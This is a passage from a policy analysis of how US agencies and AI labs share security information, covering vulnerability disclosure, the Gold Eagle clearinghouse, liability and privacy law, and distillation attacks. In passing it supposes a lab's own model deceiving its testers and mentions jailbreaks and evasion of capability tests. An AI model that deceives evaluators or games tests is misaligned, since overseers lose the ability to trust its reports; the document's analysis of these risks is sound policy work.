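A secret flaw can also leak. The NSA reportedly kept a Windows flaw for its own use until someone stole and published its hacking tool. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks used that flaw to spread around the world. Microsoft had released a fix before either attack, so most victims were organizations that hadn't installed it, but they would have had much longer to do so if Microsoft had known about the flaw from the start. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024) uses the two attacks to illustrate the conflicting interests that arise when the government uses flaws.

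The government may also underestimate how dangerous a flaw is. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft has trouble judging this. It can count its direct customers, but it may not know that another company has built Microsoft's code into a medical device or a cash machine.

The public can't check whether the agencies strike the right balance between disclosing flaws and keeping them secret. They disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, including ten they had previously decided to keep, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The appendix doesn't include the number of flaws they kept that year, and the intelligence agencies don't record how many of the disclosed flaws were repaired.

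Officials have said that they disclose more than 90 percent of the flaws they review. If the 29 flaws that agencies disclosed on first review in 2023 were 90 percent of the new cases, the agencies kept about three, but if those 29 were only half, the agencies kept another 29. Neither figure would include the flaws exempt from review.

### Whether this discourages companies from reporting flaws

Companies may hesitate to report flaws they find in other companies' software because an agency might exploit the flaws first. Zero Day describes the 2010 charter as covering flaws found by the government, its contractors and foreign partners. The 2017 policy's statement of purpose is broader and covers any new, unpublished flaw the government learns about, which could include one a company reports.

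The company can protect itself by telling the software's maker first. The government then can't keep the flaw secret from the maker, though an agency could still exploit it until users install the repair. There don't seem to be any figures on how many companies withhold flaws for this reason, so it's plausible but unproven that the concern discourages sharing. The NSA has disclosed flaws to Microsoft and other software makers, which is some evidence that it won't always keep secret the flaws it finds.

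The question matters more now that the government is asking companies to report flaws on a larger scale. Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse launched in July 2026, collects software flaws found with AI. It is run jointly by the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. FDD (2026) warns that companies will hesitate to contribute if doing so exposes them to lawsuits or antitrust claims. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report flaws. Companies may also fear that agencies will exploit a reported flaw before it is repaired, and a clear promise not to do so would address that fear.

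AI also helps agencies find more software flaws themselves, and they must decide whether to disclose each one or keep it secret. The NSA has used Mythos, a model from the AI lab Anthropic, to look for flaws in Microsoft's software, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. It is unclear whether the agency has also used the model for offensive operations. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, September 2026) argues that the government must change how it decides which flaws to keep secret, because AI will discover so many more of them.

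A board that votes on individual flaws would struggle to handle thousands. AI may also make it more likely that several governments find the same flaw within weeks. RAND's seven-year estimate predates these AI tools, so it is now a much weaker reason to keep flaws secret.

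## How AI labs and the US government share security information now

AI labs can report attacks on their own networks, as any company can, but they also have information that few others do. They can see hackers trying to misuse their models, and their newest models find many flaws in other companies' software. Since January 2025 the government has announced several ways to receive this information, but some of them are still mostly plans.

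| Channel | What goes in | Who receives it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCDC's AI playbook | Reports of attacks on AI systems and flaws in them | CISA and JCDC members | Published in January 2025, with no public figures on its use |
| AI-ISAC | Threat information related to AI | Critical infrastructure sectors | Proposed in July 2025, apparently not open |
| Commerce Department testing | Unreleased AI models | The department's AI testing center | Several labs have signed agreements |
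| Early access under Executive Order 14409 | Models with strong hacking abilities | Agencies including the NSA | The government hasn't published the framework |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws found with AI | Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department | Operating since July 2026, with no published results |
| Super Intelligence Force | Not announced | A White House task force | Active, but with no known channel for threat reports |
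| NSA work with labs | Not public | NSA | Operating, according to the NSA |
| Labs' threat reports | Accounts of how hackers misused a model | The public, and sometimes officials first | Operating |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and worrying model abilities | Other member companies | Members signed an agreement by March 2025 |

### JCDC's playbook and the proposed AI-ISAC

In January 2025 CISA published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide to reporting attacks on AI systems. JCDC prepared it after two exercises in 2024, in which officials and companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI practiced responding to such an attack. Companies that use AI but don't develop it can follow the guide too. For example, a bank could report tampering with a fraud-detection model it bought from a vendor.

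After an incident, a company uses the playbook's checklists to report how it noticed the problem, which AI systems the attacker affected and what has worked against the attack. The company marks the report with a Traffic Light Protocol color, and CISA analyzes the report and shares what the color allows. The playbook gives companies no new legal protection, so they depend on the 2015 Act.

There don't seem to be any figures on how many reports labs have sent this way. A lab can still follow the playbook's instructions, but JCDC lost most of its contractors six months after CISA published them, so the lab has little reason to expect a quick exchange.

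The Trump administration proposed a separate center for AI threats, the AI-ISAC, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Most ISACs belong to the companies that pay for them, so a center led by a department would be unusual. The AI-ISAC would share AI-related threat information among critical infrastructure sectors, which suggests that labs would supply more than they received.

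Almost a year later, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy* still described the AI-ISAC as only a recommendation, and noted that it resembled the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse may have made the AI-ISAC seem less urgent to officials. But Gold Eagle collects information about software flaws, so a power company wouldn't learn from it which hacking group had started using AI to write phishing emails.

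### What labs can offer under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse would keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, and decide which to fix first.

The order also gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies may tell a lab its model's results "as appropriate", which gives the lab no right to see them. Keeping the tests secret may stop labs from training models to do well or badly on them, but a lab may need employees with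 security clearances to find out why the NSA decided that its model crossed the threshold.

Under the voluntary framework that the same agencies had to design, a lab can do the following:

1. Ask the government whether a model in development is likely to cross the threshold.
2. If it does, give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen critical infrastructure.

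The 30-day period ends when the lab releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a lab planned to give a model to selected banks and security companies on September 1 and to everyone on October 15, the government could have it from August 2.

During that month, agencies could use the model to find security flaws before the companies responsible for fixing them have access to it. The NSA might want to keep some of those flaws secret for its own hacking, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would normally apply to them. The order calls for limits on how the government may use the model, and for protection of confidentiality and intellectual property. A lab could use those limits to rule out offensive use if the government agreed, but it would need to put them in a contract, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the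 government.

The order also rules out using this framework to create a mandatory license for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major labs might decline to take part in a voluntary framework, that the threshold might cover too few models, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Labs that take part may get closer help with security, but may also face more probing questions about a model's design, training data and test results.

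Labs also have reason to question how voluntary the arrangement is. In June, the month Trump signed the order, the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries. It relaxed the restriction weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A lab that tells officials how well its new model can hack may give them grounds to restrict it. But if the lab says nothing and officials discover the ability after release, they might react more harshly.

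The framework was due by August 1. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to models. Without the text, outsiders can't check what limits the government has accepted on its use of a model, or what happens if a lab and the NSA disagree about the threshold.

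Some labs already gave the government early access to models by another route. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI evaluate new models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and other misuse, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, that covered testing before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that those agreements didn't require anyone to publish the results. A lab could now end up giving the same model to two sets of government testers, and the classified tests may make their results harder to compare.

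### How a flaw moves through Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle on July 14, 12 days after the deadline for forming the clearinghouse. Officials wanted to deal with a surge of flaws that AI models were finding. Many of these flaws are in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, and some told reporters that AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them. Accurate reports may be hard to tell from duplicates and false alarms.

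Gold Eagle relies partly on an older system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has helped researchers and software makers handle newly found flaws since 1988. In 2020 it replaced its email-based process with VINCE, a website where the finder of a flaw, the makers of the affected products and the center's coordinators can work on a case together. CISA was already using VINCE for its own disclosure program.

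The administration hasn't published a full procedure, but official descriptions and lawyers' accounts suggest roughly where a report goes. Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in a free program used in many water utilities' control systems.

1. The lab sends Gold Eagle a description of the flaw and, ideally, a demonstration that it works.
2. Gold Eagle checks whether someone has already reported the flaw and whether it is real. This is the part that uses AI most heavily.
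3. If the report meets CISA's standards for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE. Coordinators can then bring in the program's volunteers and the companies that built the program into their products.
4. They decide how urgent the repair is. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center use a method that sorts flaws into categories of urgency, without giving them numerical scores.
5. Once a repair exists, Gold Eagle is supposed to help it reach the utilities and tell them what to do if they can't install it.

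The last step could be the most useful. A lab that finds a flaw like the one in Log4j can tell the volunteers who wrote the code, but it probably doesn't know which utilities run it.

People who report flaws through the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* may use a pseudonym and can ask the center not to share their contact details with the software's maker. The form allows up to 20,000 characters to describe the flaw and one attached file of up to 10 megabytes. That suits a researcher with one discovery, but a lab whose model had found a thousand flaws would need a more automated way to report them.

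Accounts differ on how closely Gold Eagle and VINCE are connected. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (K&L Gates, 2026) describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that sends selected reports to VINCE, while GovCIO Media & Research places it inside VINCE. In CISA's own description from August, reported by Jamison (2026) in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, Gold Eagle does the initial sorting and VINCE remains the main tool for disclosure, which is closer to K&L Gates' account.

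Some reporters at the launch heard about a new platform called "VINTS", which was probably VINCE-NT, a replacement for VINCE that CISA planned to open on September 17. According to the CERT Coordination Center, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT since November 17, though people can still contact the center through the old website.

### Who runs Gold Eagle and who takes part

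The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with contributions from CISA and the Defense Department, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The day after the launch, SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that the administration hadn't named the agency in charge of daily operations. By September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) listed all three departments as managers. The Defense Department also sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, which helped build the intake platform. A lab that submits a flaw therefore deals with several institutions, and it isn't clear which would be accountable for a mistake.

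The administration hasn't said which companies take part. Anthropic has said it would, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a senior official told reporters that Mythos would help search for flaws. The water industry's ISAC, WaterISAC, also takes part. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, WaterISAC promises to pass relevant findings to its members and tells them how to apply to join directly. The White House credits open-source organizations and infrastructure companies with helping to build the system, but doesn't name them.

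Gold Eagle has no public results either. At the launch, the White House said the program had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws, but didn't say how many. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the program would create. No figures on flaws received or repaired seem to have been published since.

### What protects a company that reports a flaw

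A senior official told The Record that the 2015 Act made Gold Eagle possible and that, without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged." Software flaws count as cyber threat indicators, so a lab's well-prepared report of one should qualify. It is less clear whether the report reaches the government by a route that gives the lab the liability shield.

K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform counts as sharing with the federal government or as using the Department of Homeland Security's channel. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* doesn't settle the question, because it bases CISA's power to receive these reports on another law, which gives the agency general authority over flaws affecting critical infrastructure.

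The answer may depend on which platform a lab uses. Carnegie Mellon is a private university, so a court might treat a report to its coordinators as sharing between private organizations. The shield would then apply regardless of the route, but the exemption from public-records requests and the limits on regulators would apply only once the report reached an agency. CISA handles its own cases in VINCE-NT, so it is easier to argue that a report there has gone straight to the Department of Homeland Security. A cautious lab could also send the same report to CISA by email, a method that DHS and DOJ guidance clearly accepts.

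Banks have an additional worry because the Treasury supervises some of them. A lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The 2015 Act limits how regulators can use shared information, but a bank may not want to rely on those limits when telling the Treasury about a flaw in its own security. An AI lab has less reason to worry about this when it reports a flaw in somebody else's software.

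Participants also take a legal risk when they act on what Gold Eagle sends them. The Act's liability shield doesn't cover the use of defensive measures, although Wiley lists it among the activities that the Act protects from lawsuits. Wiley suggests that contracts governing participation could provide protection that the Act doesn't.

People who find flaws depend on a different protection, a 2022 Justice Department policy that directs federal prosecutors not to charge anyone who breaks into a system for good-faith security research. K&L Gates points out that a later administration could withdraw the policy, and that it doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing.

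### Whether Gold Eagle will get more flaws repaired

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who runs Luta Security, thinks the shortage is in repairs, because AI already finds flaws faster than people can fix them. In Luta Security's post *Gold Eagle*, she cites Anthropic's public record of the flaws it had reported, which showed that software makers had repaired 97 of nearly 1,600 confirmed flaws, or about 6 percent. The exact number is uncertain because the post also mentions a count of 27 that hadn't changed since May. Some of the reports may also have been too recent for anyone to have fixed the flaws. Even so, a clearinghouse that only delivered more reports would make the backlog longer.

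She still sees a use for Gold Eagle if it removes duplicates and false alarms before volunteers have to read them. But Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about validation was "probably a bit outdated", because organizations using Mythos and similar models had become much better at telling real flaws from false reports. He thinks the government is more useful when it tells people about a flaw and what to do about it.

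Helping operators decide which repairs to make first seems the better case for a federal role. The government may know from intelligence which industries a foreign group is targeting, and it could use this to warn operators that one repair matters more than the other fifty. Moussouris doubts that a central office can rank repairs correctly for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency at once, because each depends on different systems. But Gold Eagle could tell all three which flaws hackers are using and let each decide what to repair first.

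The plan to avoid duplicate scanning looks weaker, because Gold Eagle can coordinate only those who join, and researchers around the world will go on examining whatever software they like. Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle could at least keep federal agencies from duplicating one another's scans.

The CERT Coordination Center may also have too few people. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that reports could wait weeks or months because the center lacked funding for enough analysts. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute said VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports before they reached the center. That should speed up sorting, but someone still has to persuade a busy volunteer or a reluctant company to write the fix. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

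A database of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service. At the launch, an official said Gold Eagle's staff were creating a way to distribute flaws without leaking them, but the administration hasn't explained how it will work. A leak is plausible, since a cyber incident in November affected systems at another part of the Treasury, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). Nothing suggests that the incident reached Gold Eagle.

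Other critics question the choice of the Treasury. The department has some claim to the job because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, but it has little experience coordinating software repairs. Moussouris says researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA, not the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, would rather "go back to the system that we had set up for this" by rehiring CISA's staff and rebuilding its partnerships. CISA responds that it helps run Gold Eagle and that the clearinghouse adds to private efforts rather than replacing them.

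The Linux Foundation started Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, to coordinate the disclosure of open-source flaws. Chainguard's Athena, whose partners include Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, does similar work, while IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Stamos thinks these efforts make a government clearinghouse unnecessary. A lab that finds a flaw in open-source code could reasonably take it to Akrites first and to Gold Eagle only if it needs a national response, which is how Lorenc expects people to use Gold Eagle.

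Moussouris wants the government to record now how many flaws are fixed, how long fixes take and how often the same flaws return, so it can compare the figures later. If Gold Eagle counts only the reports it receives, its totals will be as hard to interpret as those for AIS.

### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. An auditor might find a weakness that a lab then reports to the government, but these steps cover how companies check themselves and don't create a new channel for such reports.

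Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4. The task force will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure organizations and civil society groups, according to Geller, who found no sign that CISA is involved. That could matter legally because a lab that told the task force about an attack before telling CISA would generally lose the liability shield for that disclosure.

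The task force has been at work, since Reuters credits it with the deadline for hiring auditors. But the White House doesn't seem to have announced any way for labs to send it threat information, or any rules for protecting what they send. In late November, the White House said it was reorganizing its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, Federal News Network reported, so the officials a lab already knows may no longer be the right contacts.

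### The NSA's work with the labs

On December 8, 2026, the NSA said it was working with AI labs against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people." *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the agency made the statement partly to deny that it was slowing advances in technology. The NSA said the collaboration would let American companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence."

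One basis for this work is a national security memorandum that Trump signed on June 5. He told agencies to protect the most advanced models and the data centers that run them from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says the NSA is to contribute through its AI Security Center, alongside the Defense and Energy Departments and the Director of National Intelligence. They could share information with labs, test and research security measures with them, or give them technical support.

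The memorandum covers advanced AI technology in general, while the AI Security Center originally focused on AI that national security systems might use. A lab with no military contract therefore has a clearer claim to the NSA's help than before.

The NSA didn't name the labs in its statement or describe what the two sides exchange. The NSA could, for example, warn a lab that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit one of its engineers, and the lab could in return report suspicious logins that the NSA can't see. The NSA's usual non-disclosure agreements would keep such an exchange private. A related public advisory, issued by the government on September 8, accuses Chinese AI companies of distillation attacks, in which a company queries a rival's model on a large scale, against the rival's rules, and trains its own model on the answers.

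The NSA can help a lab protect a model from spies, decide whether the model's hacking abilities make it a covered frontier model, and use the model to look for flaws. It has already used Mythos to look for flaws. A lab may hesitate to tell the NSA about a weakness if the agency is also judging its next model, and the government hasn't said whether it keeps these roles separate.

### What labs publish and tell each other

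Labs began publicly reporting misuse of their models before most of these government channels existed. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft described how hackers linked to foreign governments had used OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has since published regular reports on the accounts it closes. Google and Anthropic publish similar reports.

In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. During its investigation, Anthropic had closed the hackers' accounts, warned the affected organizations and contacted the authorities. It first noticed the activity in mid-September, so anyone who relied on the published report learned about it roughly two months later.

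Anyone can read public reports without a membership or clearance, but each lab decides which cases to describe and how much detail to give. A lab may leave out how it caught the hackers to avoid helping other hackers. It also has a reason to prefer cases that ended well, because the reports are publicity for its security team.

Anthropic has committed to giving federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence, according to SC Media. If an agency receives a draft before publication, it can check the hackers' servers against its own intelligence and warn other victims before the hackers know they are being watched. The commitment comes from one lab, and it is unclear how far in advance officials see the material or whether they share anything in return.

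Labs exchange more sensitive details through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about AI models' flaws, threats to the models, and model abilities that could cause serious harm. For example, a member might warn the others about a new jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets a model to ignore its safety rules), because one that works on one company's model often works on another's.

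The government isn't a party to the agreement. Members that want officials to know something have to tell them separately, and a lab outside the Forum may hear nothing. The 2015 Act's liability protection and antitrust exemption can cover members when the information they exchange counts as a cyber threat indicator. For anything else, they depend on their own contracts and general antitrust law. The Forum hasn't published figures on how much its members share.

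People outside the labs also find flaws in AI models, and until recently they had no standard way to report them. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon helped create FLARE-AI, a website that turns a completed form into a machine-readable report. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* explains that the user can send the report to the model's developer, a government agency, an incident database or the Software Engineering Institute. If the flaw affects several companies' models, the recipient can coordinate the repair among those companies, much as VINCE's coordinators do for ordinary software.

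## Which kinds of AI security information the existing arrangements could carry

Congress wrote the 2015 Act to deal with attacks on computer systems. Much of what an AI lab learns, such as the address of a server that hackers used, fits that purpose. But a lab may also learn that a customer is asking how to make a biological virus more dangerous, or that its own model deceives the people testing it, and the Act covers this kind of information much less well.

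The table applies the same tests to six kinds of information. Customer-data law here means the Stored Communications Act, which limits what companies may reveal about their customers' messages. No court seems to have ruled on how the 2015 Act applies to AI labs, so the entries are judgments about typical cases.

| Information | Cyber threat indicator? | 2015 Act's protections | Does customer-data law stand in the way? | Does antitrust law? | Who in government could act | What the lab risks |
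|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws found by a model | Yes | Full, if the lab uses the right route | Rarely | No, exempt | CISA, Gold Eagle | An agency exploits the flaw before its repair |
| Hackers' use of a model | Mostly | Full for details of the attack | Yes, for the rest of a conversation | No, exempt | FBI, CISA, NSA | Blame for the misuse, and customers' trust |
| Attempts to steal model weights | Yes for hacking, doubtful for recruiting staff | Full for hacking | Rarely | No for hacking | FBI, NSA, CISA | Exposing weak security |
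| Distillation attacks | Depends on the method | Uncertain | Partly | Possibly | NSA, CISA, FBI | Revealing customers and detection methods |
| Biological and other non-cyber misuse | Usually no | Usually none | Yes, except in an emergency | Possibly | FBI, but through no set channel | Reporting an innocent person |
| Dangerous behavior by the lab's own model | Yes if it attacks a system, otherwise usually no | Partial | Rarely, in internal tests | Possibly, if labs discuss release plans | CISA, FBI, CAISI | Lawsuits and restrictions on the model |

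### What a lab may reveal about its customers

The Stored Communications Act (in the U.S. Code as *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*) protects the contents of messages more strictly than records about a customer, such as a name or payment details. A company that offers the public a communication or remote computing service generally can't give contents to anyone or customer records to a government agency, but it can give customer records to another company. Under this law, a lab could tell a rival which account sent suspicious prompts. It would need an exception to show the rival the prompts, or to give the FBI either the prompts or the account details.

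Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the law covers both sides of a chatbot conversation. Courts have long treated what people type into a website as a communication, even though only a computer receives it. Pfefferkorn also cites a federal warrant to OpenAI that relied on the law, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from a standard form. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* also concludes that the law probably covers AI chat providers.

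Some labs could argue that the rule for remote computing services doesn't protect their customers' chats. The rule covers contents only if the provider isn't allowed to access them for purposes other than providing the service, and these labs' terms let them train models on chats. But such a lab might still count as a communication service, so a cautious lab would assume that the law applies.

The law has several exceptions. A lab can disclose contents if the customer consents, or if it needs to protect its own rights or property. It can disclose them to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury. It can also give the police contents that it came across inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime, but this exception fits poorly when a lab has deliberately searched for misuse.

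The 2015 Act allows more sharing than the older exceptions do, because its permission to share indicators overrides other laws. Under the Act, a lab can share a prompt if others need it to recognize an attack. If Congress lets the Act expire on December 11, only the older exceptions will cover what labs share after that.

The digital rights group EFF argues that the government must get a warrant to make a company hand over prompts. Voluntary sharing involves no warrant, so no judge checks whether the lab had good reason to suspect the customer. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI's policy is to give law enforcement users' content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. A lab with such a policy would weaken it by volunteering whole conversations, which is another reason to share only the parts that describe an attack.

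### Software flaws found by a model

A security vulnerability is an indicator under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), whether a person or a model found it. The existing arrangements carry vulnerability information best, although it is still unclear which routes into Gold Eagle give a lab the liability shield.

Reporting a flaw is more complicated when a lab's model finds it while working for a customer. Suppose a bank asks the model to check its private software, and the model finds a flaw in a free component that many other companies use. The 2015 Act may permit the lab to report the flaw despite the Stored Communications Act. But according to the U.S. Code, the 2015 Act leaves existing contracts in force, so the bank could object if the lab had promised confidentiality. The lab would do better to ask the bank for permission, or to find the flaw again by running its own scan of the free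 component.

### Hackers' use of a model

Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's model in 2025 to carry out 80 to 90 percent of a hacking campaign while people supervised, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). Anthropic detected the activity through its own monitoring. Much of what a lab learns in such a case qualifies as an indicator, including the attackers' servers, their methods and the organizations they reached.

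Suppose a lab finds 400 messages from a suspected hacker. Twelve help with breaking into a hospital's network, and the rest are about a holiday. The lab can share the 12, along with account details that help identify the attacker. The 2015 Act doesn't cover the holiday messages because they aren't necessary to describe the attack. Before sharing anything, the lab also has to be reasonably sure that the suspect isn't a security researcher, since researchers might ask a model very similar questions.

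Other criminals use models without attacking a computer. A fraudster who has a model write love letters to lonely people may cause serious harm, but the letters don't threaten anyone's network. Letters that trick a victim into revealing a password are much easier to treat as cyber threat indicators.

### Attempts to steal model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards or permission. If hackers break into a lab's network to steal the weights, the lab can share what it finds, just as a bank can share details of malware found on its network. The government may use the information to prosecute espionage and theft of trade secrets, which the lab probably wants.

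Employees can steal AI secrets too. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). An employee who copies secret files without permission also threatens the confidentiality of information on a computer, so evidence of the copying probably qualifies.

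The Act's definition doesn't seem to cover a foreign agent's offer of money to an engineer. The agent hasn't yet touched a computer, and although the definition includes tricks that make a legitimate user help an attacker "unwittingly", an engineer who takes a bribe knows what is happening. The gap matters because the NSA says that foreign intelligence services are targeting labs' people as well as their models. The lab can still report the approach to the FBI. But if it warned a rival that the engineer was a spy, and the engineer turned out to be innocent and sued, the Act probably wouldn't protect the lab.

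### How distillation attacks work

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that they had suffered distillation attacks, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a rival's model. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges across 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That averages about 670 per account, which an ordinary programmer might also reach. To detect an attack, a lab therefore has to notice what thousands of accounts have in common, and some of those accounts may belong to a different lab's customers.

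In September the government published its own account, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government probably knew about it.

They also describe the companies' methods. The companies buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which get around the labs' ban on customers in China. Teams of developers share premium subscriptions. If a lab blocks one route, software switches to another. The companies also check whether a lab has started giving them worse answers.

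Some details of the advisory don't fit together. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. They count Claude Sonnet 4.5 among these, but Anthropic didn't release it until September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot allegedly used, though OpenAI lets anyone download it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which OpenAI and Anthropic had already made against three of the six companies. But the agencies may have relied partly on the labs' data, so the advisory may not independently confirm it.

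The agencies recommend that labs look for suspicious accounts, subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers, and compare activity with other labs, cloud platforms and resellers. A paying customer mistaken for a distiller could sue over getting worse answers, and the 2015 Act's liability shield doesn't cover defensive measures.

### Whether the 2015 Act covers distillation

Labs can share information about distillation under the Act only if it counts as a cybersecurity threat to a system or the information in it. A lab can argue that distillers extract confidential reasoning from its model, but the distillers can answer that they damaged nothing and received only what the lab sells to everyone else.

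Congress also excluded any action that "solely" violates consumer terms of service. The result depends on how the distiller got the answers.

| What the distiller does | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Trains a model on answers from an ordinary personal subscription | Excluded, because it only breaks consumer terms |
| Shares premium personal subscriptions among a team | Probably excluded for the same reason |
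| Buys access under a business contract and trains a rival model | The consumer exclusion doesn't apply, but the lab still has to show a threat to its system or information |
| Uses false identities or a reseller to get around a ban | Stronger case, if the ban counts as a security control |
| Tricks the model into revealing reasoning that the lab hides | Stronger case, because the target is confidential information |
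| Logs in with somebody else's stolen password | Covered |

Large campaigns mix several of these methods, which supports the labs' argument. But when a lab first notices a campaign, it may know only that many accounts are asking similar questions. That is when it most needs other labs' data, and it can't yet show that the accounts did anything more than break its terms.

Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI". He also said the law would "absolutely" benefit from definitions that deal with distillation. Both statements seem right, because a lab's lawyer can defend sharing in the stronger cases, but an engineer who has to decide within an hour needs a clearer rule.

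The Stored Communications Act is less of an obstacle here than in other cases of misuse, because the lab is protecting its own property. That justification would be weaker if the lab showed its customers' prompts to a rival only to help the rival. The lab can give customer records to other companies without needing an exception.

### Rivals comparing their customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun exchanging information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption protects them only where the information concerns a cybersecurity threat, and even then it doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists.

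If three labs compiled a list of suspected resellers and all agreed to drop them, a reseller that had done nothing wrong could argue that its suppliers had organized a boycott. The labs would take less risk if they exchanged patterns of use that suggest distillation and each decided alone which accounts to close.

Antitrust officials have some reason to watch this cooperation. Labs' terms often forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model, so enforcing those terms also protects the labs from competition. The agencies call distillation a "legitimate and useful technique" in research. A startup that uses it might be hard to distinguish from a Chinese company using a reseller to hide its identity.

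The government can add information that labs lack, such as who owns a reseller. According to ASIS International, the White House said in an April memo that it planned to tell American AI companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate. The public advisory came five months later, and a distiller could have replaced its accounts many times by then. A private warning about one reseller would be more useful if it came within days.

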